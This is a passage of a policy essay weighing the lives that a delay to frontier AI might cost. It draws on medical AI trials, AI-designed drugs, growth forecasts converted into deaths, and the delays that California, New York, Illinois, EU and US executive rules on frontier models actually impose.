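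*Levers for Biological Progress*, Asimov Press' reply to the 2024 essay, calls the vision inspiring but argues that biologists would first have to run experiments faster and collect better data. Even Bostrom, who thinks superintelligence could cure every disease, doubts that systems just short of it would lower death rates quickly. He points out that new treatments have to go through long trials and then take more time to reach most of the world.

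### Breast screening

One of the largest randomised trials of medical AI took place within Sweden's national breast screening programme and split 105,934 women into two groups. In the first group, a commercial AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. In the second group, two radiologists read each scan without AI.

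In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) tested whether AI-supported reading was no worse than the usual method. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. AI-supported reading met the standard, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 under the usual method, according to HealthDay (2026).

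AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports a 12% fall, but this comes from comparing only about 82 cancers with about 93. With numbers this small, the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

Other results are firmer. The ASCO Post reports that in one trial, AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers at screening without more false alarms. It also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, which could matter most where radiologists are scarce. But some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that would never have harmed anyone, and the trial didn't measure deaths.

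Breast cancer kills about 670,000 people a year. If AI reading prevented 12% of those deaths, it would save roughly 80,000 lives a year. That is 0.13% of deaths from all causes worldwide, and less than a hundredth of what Amodei forecasts for cancer. The 12% assumption is generous, because many of the women who die of breast cancer live in countries without screening programmes.

Narrow tools can also make doctors worse at working without them. At four Polish centres, doctors began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When they later worked without it, they found growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before they had the AI. The study compared only two periods, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

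### Drugs designed with AI

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that often kills within five years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to identify the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. According to BiopharmaTrend (2025), the company tested it on 71 patients at 22 sites in China, randomly assigning them to a placebo or one of three doses. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

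Each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether anyone lives longer. Lung capacity is only a surrogate endpoint, as heart rhythm was for encainide. Drug Discovery and Development reports that serious side effects from treatment were about as rare on the drug as on the placebo. The side effects that made patients stop treatment were mostly liver damage or diarrhoea.

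Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much further along. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI. In two large trials, psoriasis improved by at least 90% after 16 weeks in 61% and 52% of patients, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026), compared with about 16% of those on apremilast, an older pill, and 5% or less of those on placebo. In a later trial, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in over 35% of patients, more than 2.5 times the rate for a rival pill that acts on the same protein.

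Takeda, the drug's owner, has tested it on nearly 3,000 people and expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. These trials are the best evidence so far that AI can help produce a drug that works. But psoriasis rarely kills, so the drug would improve many lives but prevent few deaths. The harm of delaying it would therefore appear in a count of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) but barely in a count of deaths.

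China has conditionally approved Mprosevir, a pill for mild to moderate covid that its makers describe as AI-assisted, according to *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* in the state newspaper Global Times. A chemical screening method first reduced a library of 49 billion compounds to just over 100 candidates. An AI model then cut these to nine within days, and six of the nine worked well in laboratory tests. The developers took three and a half years to go from finding Mprosevir to finishing its trials.

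The US FDA had approved no AI-discovered drug by February 2026, according to *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026). Counts of the drugs still in trials depend on what qualifies as AI-designed. Madura Jayatunga and co-authors counted 75 drugs from specialist AI companies that entered human trials between 2015 and 2023. Only ten had completed Phase II, the stage at which companies usually first look for evidence that a drug works in patients, and four of those ten had succeeded.

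The record since then looks better. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reported in November 2026 that 45% of AI companies' drugs now advance from Phase II, compared with 29% across the industry. If success rates at the other stages stayed the same, about one in eight drugs entering human trials would win approval instead of one in twelve. The 45% figure rests on limited data, though, and AI companies may have chosen easier targets. Zasocitinib, for instance, acts on a protein that an approved drug had already shown to be a good target.

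Investors expect much more than the trials have shown. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company related to Google DeepMind, has raised at least $7.7 billion without testing a drug on people, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

### Language models as medical advisers

General-purpose language models have reached doctors and patients faster than AI-designed drugs, with mixed results. In a 2024 American trial, Ethan Goh and co-authors gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance.

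A larger study in Nairobi had more encouraging results. Penda Health, a chain of clinics, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checked clinicians' decisions during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Independent doctors reviewed a sample and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. However, the two groups' patients reported similar recoveries, and OpenAI had an interest in the result.

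The public seems to get less from the same technology. Researchers at Oxford asked 1,298 people in Britain what they would do in various medical scenarios. Language models alone identified relevant conditions in 95% of cases, but people using the models did so in about a third, no better than people using their usual methods. Those using the models often left out important details or overlooked a correct suggestion.

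Models can also give dangerous advice. In the 2026 test that The Progressive cites, a model underestimated 52% of emergencies. It recognised textbook cases such as strokes, but in some cases of a life-threatening complication of diabetes it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. The test used written cases, so it doesn't show how many real patients come to harm, but a rule that delayed such a product until it did better would probably save some lives as well as lose some.

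The newest models may well do better than those in the published trials. But in two of these studies, users got far less out of the models than the models could provide. Where that is the main obstacle, better software and training for today's models would help patients sooner than a more capable model would.

### From a drug target to a patient

Advances in frontier AI reach patients to varying degrees, and drug development shows why. In 2010, Steven Paul and co-authors estimated how long each stage typically takes.

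| Stage | Typical length in years | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule that acts on a chosen target | 4.5 | Design, chemistry and laboratory tests |
| Safety tests before human use | 1 | Animal studies |
| Phase I | 1.5 | Testing safety and dose in a few people |
| Phase II | 2.5 | Recruiting patients and seeing whether they improve |
| Phase III | 2.5 | Following hundreds or thousands of patients |
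| Application, review and launch | 1.5 | The regulator and the company |

The 13.5-year total excludes the time needed to find a target. Sevabertinib, a lung cancer drug that didn't come from AI, took longer. In 2005, Broad Institute scientists reported the mutation that led to it. They began a drug programme with Bayer in 2013, and the FDA approved the drug in 2025. The FDA's review took only months of those twenty years.

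If frontier AI is delayed by six months, slow drug trials don't shorten that delay for patients. Suppose a future model finds a cure that nobody could have found without it, and the remaining tests and review take nine years. Patients get the drug nine years after the discovery, whenever that happens. If the model arrives six months late, the drug does too, so the pass-through is 1.

The loss is smaller when people would have done the same work more slowly. If AI does a stage of research *s* times as fast as people can, and arrives late while they are already working on it, then:

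Pass-through = 1 − 1/*s*

Researchers still make progress at the old speed during a delay, so a project is set back by less than the full delay. Rentosertib took 18 months to get from a target to a candidate drug, a stage that usually takes three to four years, according to Singh. AI therefore made that stage 2 to 2.7 times as fast. At those speeds, a six-month delay in the AI would have set back a project already under way by three to four months. With the tenfold speed-up Amodei forecasts for major discoveries, the setback would be about five and a half months.

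The loss can also be zero when candidate drugs have to queue for trials. Suppose a drug would be ready for Phase II in January 2028, but no trial site has room until January 2029. With a six-month delay in AI, the drug would be ready in July 2028 and its trial would still start in January 2029. If a site has room from April 2028, the same delay postpones the trial by three months. Amodei expects queues of this kind. Even with a queue, a better model might choose better candidates for the scarce places, so a delay could result in worse drugs being tested, even if trials start no later.

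For drugs already in trials, delaying frontier AI matters only if AI would have sped up the trials. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) reports Anthropic's claim that Novo Nordisk cut the time it takes to write clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. That would get a drug to patients up to ten weeks sooner, but only if the trial or the application was waiting for the document.

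Amodei argues that clinical trials take years mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. A drug with a large effect could get through in about a year, as the covid vaccines did in nine months. But covid was spreading so fast that the vaccine trials soon had enough cases to compare. Even if a drug prevented Alzheimer's just as effectively, researchers would have to wait years for the untreated group to fall ill.

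Medical software can skip most of these stages, but its effects on patients still take time to measure. The Swedish trial finished enrolling women in December 2022 but didn't report on interval cancers until January 2026, because cancers missed at screening take time to appear. Hospitals that insist on such evidence would have to wait for it even if they bought a more capable model.

### Whether narrow AI would be enough

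Safety advocates mainly reply that a pause in frontier AI development would preserve most of these benefits. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that people can have most of what they want from AI, including medical advances, by building tools instead of general systems that act on their own.

The trials largely support him. The software that reads mammograms was trained on more than 200,000 of them and has no general language ability. Rentosertib came from Insilico's own drug-discovery software, and zasocitinib from methods that combine machine learning with simulations of how molecules behave. Takeda agreed to buy zasocitinib in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so general language models had no part in designing it. The clinician studies did use general models, but those models already exist and would remain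 available during a pause.

Narrow models are also still improving. Townhall mentions AlphaGenome, a Google model that predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity. Biologists can't test all nine billion possible single-letter changes in a laboratory, so they can use the model's predictions to choose which ones to study.

Bostrom accepts that specialised AI might produce effective anti-ageing treatments before anyone builds superintelligence, and he considers this more plausible if general AI is still several decades away. He thinks people could then reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence, which is the riskier technology.

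Clinical trial results so far are a poor guide to what general models will contribute to medicine. A drug that finishes Phase III in 2026 was discovered years earlier, when general models couldn't have helped much with chemistry. Even if these models now did half the work of drug discovery, hardly any of the resulting drugs would reach large trials before the 2030s. Judging what a pause would postpone therefore requires looking at laboratory research, where the evidence is newer and weaker.

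### The enzyme dispute

An Anthropic announcement in September 2026 looked like evidence for general models. The company had asked its Claude model to search a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 software agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. Anthropic said this would have taken an expert weeks or months.

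One AI agent found a string of short, repeating pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats lay beside the gene for an enzyme and the gene for an unknown protein, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Human scientists then ran the laboratory experiments. Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might be a new gene-editing mechanism.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their results, but they had regularly used Claude for code and manuscripts and had shared key findings with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes his worry that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". Anthropic replied that it hadn't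 trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

Outsiders can't check either account of what went into the training. If Mestre's suspicion is right, we can learn little from the episode about Claude's ability to discover things. But if Anthropic is right, a general model independently found in a day something that specialists had also thought worth years of study. This would be good evidence that general models can speed up the early part of research, though the Copenhagen group presumably spent much of those years on work other than finding the sequences.

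On either account, the discovery would probably have come soon even without Claude. Mestre's group says it made the central finding more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, and he had recently finished his doctorate on the subject. Amodei also said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable system.

The discovery is also a long way from treating patients. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, as saying the results "don’t demonstrate gene editing". Anthropic doesn't yet know what the system does. Scientists first showed in 2012 that CRISPR could be used to cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. If the new system proves useful and takes as long to develop, it won't treat anyone before the late 2030s.

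The dispute weakens the claim that medicine needs only narrow AI, because a general model did at least part of the work. It doesn't show that a pause would have prevented that work. The version of Claude that searched the database already existed, and biologists could keep using it for such searches during a pause on more capable models. A pause would postpone the research that only a better model could do.

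Nobody knows how large that part is, but it needn't be large to matter. Suppose narrow and existing models could deliver three quarters of the fall in cancer deaths that Amodei forecasts, and the other quarter required better models. With a pass-through of 0.9 for that quarter, a six-month pause would lead to about a million cancer deaths instead of 4.6 million. The pause would still have to lower extinction risk by about 1 in 8,000 to make up for those deaths.

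## Lost economic growth and its conversion into deaths

Delaying AI could cause deaths even if it delayed no medicines. If AI makes workers more productive, slower AI leaves people with lower incomes than they would have had, and poorer people die younger on average. Economists often call this idea "richer is safer". James Broughel applied it to AI in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Important question*, a piece on how many people new AI regulations will kill. He was criticizing a White House draft under which federal agencies would have to assess the AI systems they use. This is much less restrictive than a pause, but he argues that any rule that imposes costs affects the risk of death.

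Counting these deaths requires a forecast of how much AI will add to economic output and an estimate of how much lost income leads to one death. The forecasts alone differ by a factor of more than 300.

### Forecasts of growth

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, makes one of the lowest forecasts by working up from individual tasks:

Productivity gain = share of tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

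He expects companies to find AI profitable for only about 5% of tasks within ten years, according to OODA Loop's *A new look at the economics of AI*. On that forecast, total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by at most 0.66% over the decade. Together, the two figures imply an average saving of about 13% on the affected tasks.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, applied a formula like Acemoglu's to their own reading of the evidence and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times his estimate. When they instead assumed that AI would follow the pattern of earlier technological revolutions, they got 0.8 to 1.3 points. The formula counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out any gains from AI speeding up invention.

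*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, centres on a feedback loop. Companies invest in chips and research, which increases computing power and produces software that uses it better. AI can then automate a larger share of tasks, the economy produces more, and investors put part of the extra output into more chips and research. On its default settings, the model projects 23% economic growth in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls this "far too aggressive to be plausible" and describes optional settings that slow growth, for instance by making investors unsure how far automation will go. The default model also puts 20% of world output into AI immediately, which Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* calls unrealistic. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* still listed calibrating the model with real data as future work.

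Most economists expect something in between. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about the American economy. The median member of each group expected growth of 2.5% a year, while government and private forecasters typically expect about 1.7% in the long run. Economists expected growth to reach 3.5% by 2050 if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Experts disagreed mainly about how such AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would exist.

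### What AI has done to output so far

Some of the best measurements come from software, where AI tools spread early. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared their later output.

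Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (small batches of saved code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but people's total use of new apps didn't.

The gains shrink because people still have to review the code and decide what to ship. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. *GATE*'s default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6 between tasks, so its bottlenecks are looser than those the economists found in software. Epoch AI says that tightening the bottlenecks usually doesn't prevent very fast growth in the model. The GitHub study can't measure code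 quality directly and leaves out software that companies write for themselves.

Economy-wide productivity growth had not increased by the time Furman wrote *Regulating AI*. Powerful technologies can take decades to raise it, so this doesn't rule out the high forecasts.

### Two ways to set money against deaths

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay to prevent one death among them on average, as inferred from people's choices. If 10,000 workers each accept $940 in extra pay for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the group receives $9.4 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation recommended that value for 2015, and officials use such values to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

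This doesn't tell them how many people die when incomes fall. To estimate that, Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, start from the share of each extra dollar that Americans spend on health, which they put at 7.6 to 12.5 cents. People who lose a dollar presumably cut their health spending by the same amount. If $9.4 million of health spending prevents one death, then:

Lost income per extra death = value of a statistical life ÷ share of each extra dollar spent on health

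One death is expected for every $75.4 million to $123.2 million of spending, by one estimate, with a midpoint of $99.3 million in 2015 dollars. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) updated the midpoint to $108.5 million for 2019, with a range of $83.1 million to $133.8 million. Viscusi has applied the method to war as well as regulation. Vanderbilt University's *Post-9/11 wars may have killed twice as many Americans at home* (2019) describes his estimate of the deaths caused by diverting money to the military.

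Suppose an AI rule costs Americans $30 billion a year, about 0.1% of national income. At $108.5 million per death, it would lead to about 280 extra deaths a year, or between 220 and 360 across the range. Dividing the $30 billion by the value of a statistical life instead gives the number of lives the rule would have to save each year to justify its cost, about 3,200, rather than a death toll. If the rule saved 1,000 lives a year, it would prevent more deaths than it caused but still fail a cost-benefit test.

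A rule that reduces extinction risk needs only a small effect to meet either threshold. Lowering the probability of extinction by about 1 in 30 million would offset 280 deaths, and lowering it by about 1 in 2.6 million would save 3,200 lives in expectation. The economist Charles Jones argues in *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* that the high values governments place on life can also justify spending heavily on AI safety.

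The death toll depends mostly on the growth forecast. If AI raises annual growth by one percentage point, a one-year delay leaves income about 1% lower for as long as the faster growth continues. The table applies this to a $30 trillion American economy, with a pass-through of 1.

| Forecast | Growth from AI, points a year | Income lost each year | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.066 | $20 billion | 180 |
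| Aghion and Bunel, median | 0.68 | $204 billion | 1,900 |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid AI progress | 1.8 | $540 billion | 5,000 |
| *GATE*, default for 2027 | 23 | $6.9 trillion | 64,000 |

The last row applies Broughel and Viscusi's rate to too large a change in income, since the rate describes small changes. Even so, the resulting death toll is tiny compared with the 31 million deaths a year that a delay would cause if AI could cure most major diseases.

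### Why economists dispute the conversion

In 1992, White House budget officials suspended their review of a workplace air-quality rule because its costs might lower incomes and cause more deaths than the rule prevented. Congressional auditors objected that although income and death rates were correlated, nobody had shown that lower income caused the deaths.

Income and health are correlated partly because illness stops people earning and education may improve both pay and health. Earlier American studies that worked directly from this correlation found one extra death for every $8 million to $26 million of lost income. At that rate, the $30 billion would mean 1,150 to 3,750 deaths a year. Broughel and Viscusi think those studies exaggerate the toll, and their own method gives a more cautious count.

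Studies of people whose incomes changed by luck give mixed results. One found that Swedish lottery winners were less likely to die, but a later one found no effect on adult deaths. In American counties where a Native American casino opened, mortality was 2% lower four or more years later. But after a change in the law gave pensioners born before 1917 larger payments than those born just afterwards, the group with larger payments had the higher death rate. Broughel and Viscusi suspect that income matters most in childhood, in which case short studies of adults would miss much of its effect.

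Their method avoids relying on the correlation but assumes that one more person dies for every $9.4 million that people cut from health spending. The number of deaths could depend more on which spending they cut than on how much. When some American states expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, they spent less than $0.9 million per life saved. Cutting that kind of spending would cause roughly ten times as many deaths per dollar as the method assumes, while cutting useless treatment would cause none.

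The value of a statistical life also has critics. Ackerman and Heinzerling, in *The $6.1 Million Question*, see good reasons to reject putting a price on life at all. Broughel and Viscusi, who developed the conversion, disagree about the measure, which is its main input. Broughel finds conceptual problems with it in *Rethinking the Value of Life*, and Viscusi defended it against him in *Failing to Think Properly About the Value of a Statistical Life* (The Regulatory Review, 2020).

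The death toll also depends on who loses the income. One American study estimated that a loss has to be about twice as large to cause a death among the richest fifth of the population as among the poorest. Slower AI might even leave some workers better off. In one model that Karger and colleagues describe, AI could push productivity growth above 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains. Suppose a delay costs shareholders $40 billion and saves workers $10 billion in wages, for the same net loss of $30 billion. If every $160 million that shareholders lose causes one death and every $80 million that workers keep prevents one, the delay causes 250 deaths and prevents 125. The net toll is then 125, less than half the original 280.

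The American rate probably underestimates deaths in poor countries. Higher incomes there reduce deaths among infants and children, so each dollar of lost growth is likely to cause more deaths than in the United States.

### If the frontier stood still

As in medicine, companies could keep finding uses for existing models during a pause. Aghion and Bunel's task-based forecast starts from work that GPT-4 could do with suitable software around it, and Acemoglu's also uses existing estimates of which tasks AI can affect. A pause would therefore prevent little of the growth in the table's first two rows. The last two rows depend on better models, but they assume AI that can do most human work, which is the kind safety advocates fear most.

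Existing AI tools could also be used more widely and more effectively. By the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were writing about a third of new software functions with AI's help, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Experienced programmers got the productivity gains, although less experienced ones used AI more. If less experienced programmers learned to use the same tools well, output could rise without a new model.

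But Demirer and colleagues also found large gains from newer tools. Autocomplete, which became widely available in 2022, raised releases by only 10%, and the agents that followed brought the total to 30%. The effects grew around the launches of major models. If developers had stopped improving their models in 2022, programmers would probably have missed most of the 30% gain.

Proponents of faster AI add that the loss from a delay compounds. Broughel's example in the Competitive Enterprise Institute article is a rule that costs $1 billion now and saves 50 lives after five years. At one death per $75 million lost, that cost would lead to about 13 deaths. He assumes that three quarters of the money would otherwise have gone into investments earning 7% a year, and that the loss needed to cause a death rises by 2% a year as people get richer. He expects the deaths to offset the 50 lives saved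 after about ten years, but on his figures, there would be only about 19 deaths by then, and it would take about 33 years to reach 50.

Whether the loss from delaying AI compounds depends on how AI affects growth. If AI gives the economy a single boost, a country that gets it a year late eventually catches up. If AI permanently raises the growth rate, the gap never closes, and it grows in dollars but stays the same as a share of income.

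If AI would raise American growth from 2% to 3% a year, a one-year delay costs 1% of national income, which is $300 billion a year at first and about $540 billion a year two decades later. If the loss needed to cause one death rises by 2% a year, annual deaths from the delay rise from about 2,800 to 3,400 and total roughly 60,000 over the two decades. A cut in extinction risk of about 1 in 140,000 would offset those American deaths. Including deaths in the rest of the world would raise the required cut.

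## How much delay AI safety laws impose

The death tolls estimated so far depend on an assumed delay, usually of six months or a year. Three American states and the European Union now have laws on frontier AI, so the assumed delay can be compared with the delay these laws actually impose. The laws mostly require paperwork, and none requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

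### When a duty adds time

A duty delays a model only if the developer finishes it after the day on which the model would otherwise have come out:

Days added = day the duty is finished − day the model would otherwise be released (or zero, if the result is negative)

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 May, because it needs two months to run its own tests and prepare its servers. Outside testers need 30 days. If the company lets them start on 10 March, they finish on 9 April and the release stays on 1 May. If it waits until 15 April, they finish on 15 May and the release is delayed by 14 days.

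The total delay also depends on what has to wait. If the rule holds back only the public release, the company can train the next model in the meantime, so every model comes out 14 days late but the delays don't add up. If the company also can't use a new model in its own research until the wait is over, each delay adds to the last, which is how Häggström gets 84 days over six generations from Anthropic's 14-day rule.

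### California, New York and Illinois

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its requirements are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the results. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

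A company that has done its assessments can publish the report and release the model at the same time, because the report is due "before, or concurrently with" the release and no official has to read it first. A system card, which big developers already publish with their models, is enough to meet the requirement.

SB 53 could still delay a release indirectly, because it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company commits in its framework to testing every model for a month, California can fine it for releasing one after two weeks. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

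New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same thresholds as California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, amendments have brought the two laws closer, but notable differences remain. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the report due with each new model is much the same, but the framework must describe "in detail" how a large developer handles each topic, while California's need only describe how the developer approaches it. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. A large developer also may not build or release a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's expenses. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the law has no approval step. Developers file it every two years, or sooner if something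 changes.

The version of the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final text does not include the ban.

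Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three laws to require independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the version that the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks once a year whether the company has met the law's requirements, and the company publishes the findings within 30 days of receiving them. The audit covers the company's conduct over the year, however many models it releases, and no release has to wait for it.

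### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and can often do so during training.

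The European Commission doesn't approve models before release, although it can later order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that spells out their duties; Meta is the best-known developer to refuse. Signatories promise to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time a model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later.

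The European duties are more likely than the American ones to delay a release, because they require a developer that finds a serious risk to reduce it. They set no minimum waiting period, so the delay is the time that evaluations and fixes take beyond what the developer would have spent on them anyway.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, comes closest to a waiting period, but it is voluntary. It tells officials to set up a framework under which developers can give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", which might include operators of power grids and banks. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

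Under President Trump's executive order, the 30 days for government review end when trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't say how long their early access lasts. The order could therefore delay public release by more than 30 days, unless the developer would have given partners early access anyway. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, like much of the press, instead describes a review before public release.

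SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Politico report that the first draft allowed a longer review, of up to 90 days. The White House postponed the signing over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the voluntary framework may be mandatory in practice. A company that sells to the government, for instance, may not feel free to refuse. If every developer took part and each release were delayed by the full 30 days, the harm would be modest but not trivial. The delay would lead to about 51,000 deaths if the AI would eventually prevent 1% of deaths and its benefits also arrived 30 days later (a pass-through of 1). Cutting extinction risk by about 1 in 163,000 would offset those deaths.

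| Rule | Kind of duty | Binding? | Days added before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, report with each model, incident reports | Yes, since January 2026 | 0 if the developer's own assessments are done |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California, plus a filing and a fee | From January 2027 | 0 once the developer has filed |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | From 2027, in stages | 0, since no release waits for the audit |
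| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation; evaluation and risk reduction for the largest models | Yes, enforceable since August 2026 | No fixed wait; any extra time for evaluation and repairs |
| US executive order | Government access to models with advanced hacking abilities | No | 0 to 30 before release to partners, plus any extra time with partners |

### How long tests have taken

If a law made release wait for outside tests, the delay would depend on how long testers need and how early they can start. Past tests give some idea of the likely delay. OpenAI spent about seven months testing and refining GPT-4 between finishing its training in August 2022 and releasing it in March 2023. Later tests were much shorter. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o into a week. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities,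 had access to OpenAI's o3 for about three weeks before its release in April 2025, and to GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release.

The American and British governments' AI institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They published their report four weeks after the release, so Anthropic did not have to wait for them to write it up. The American institute, now called CAISI, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers, looking mainly at hacking and at biological and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

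The companies were preparing their launches during these testing periods, so the periods don't measure delay. They also reflect how much time the companies gave testers, who might have wanted more. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. If a law required a two-month test and a company would otherwise have released its model after three weeks, the law would add more than five weeks.

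Amodei supported all three state laws, but he no longer thinks transparency is enough. He now proposes mandatory testing, which would be the first American requirement to make a release depend on the judgment of someone other than the developer. Evidence that current laws cause almost no delay therefore doesn't apply to his proposal.

### What compliance costs, and who pays

A rule that doesn't delay any release can still cost money. The largest American estimate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's claim that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. If the government collects about 17% of extra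 output in tax, the claim implies roughly $330 billion a year in lost output. At Broughel and Viscusi's rate of one death per $108.5 million, that would mean about 3,000 American deaths a year.

That would be a serious toll, but the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and its members would benefit from the change it recommends. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, few of which concern frontier models.

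A European estimate has a similar problem. In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, estimated that the proposed AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years. It based this on a study by researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, for the European Commission. The CEPS researchers objected that their cost figure applied only to "high-risk" uses, perhaps 5–15% of AI systems, and to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. Neither estimate included the cost of duties on general-purpose models, which weren't in the proposal yet.

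A rough calculation suggests that the direct cost of the state frontier laws is small. If a large developer employs 20 people full time on compliance at $400,000 each, it spends $8 million a year, or 1.6% of revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. Ten such developers would spend $80 million a year, which corresponds to less than one death a year at the rate above.

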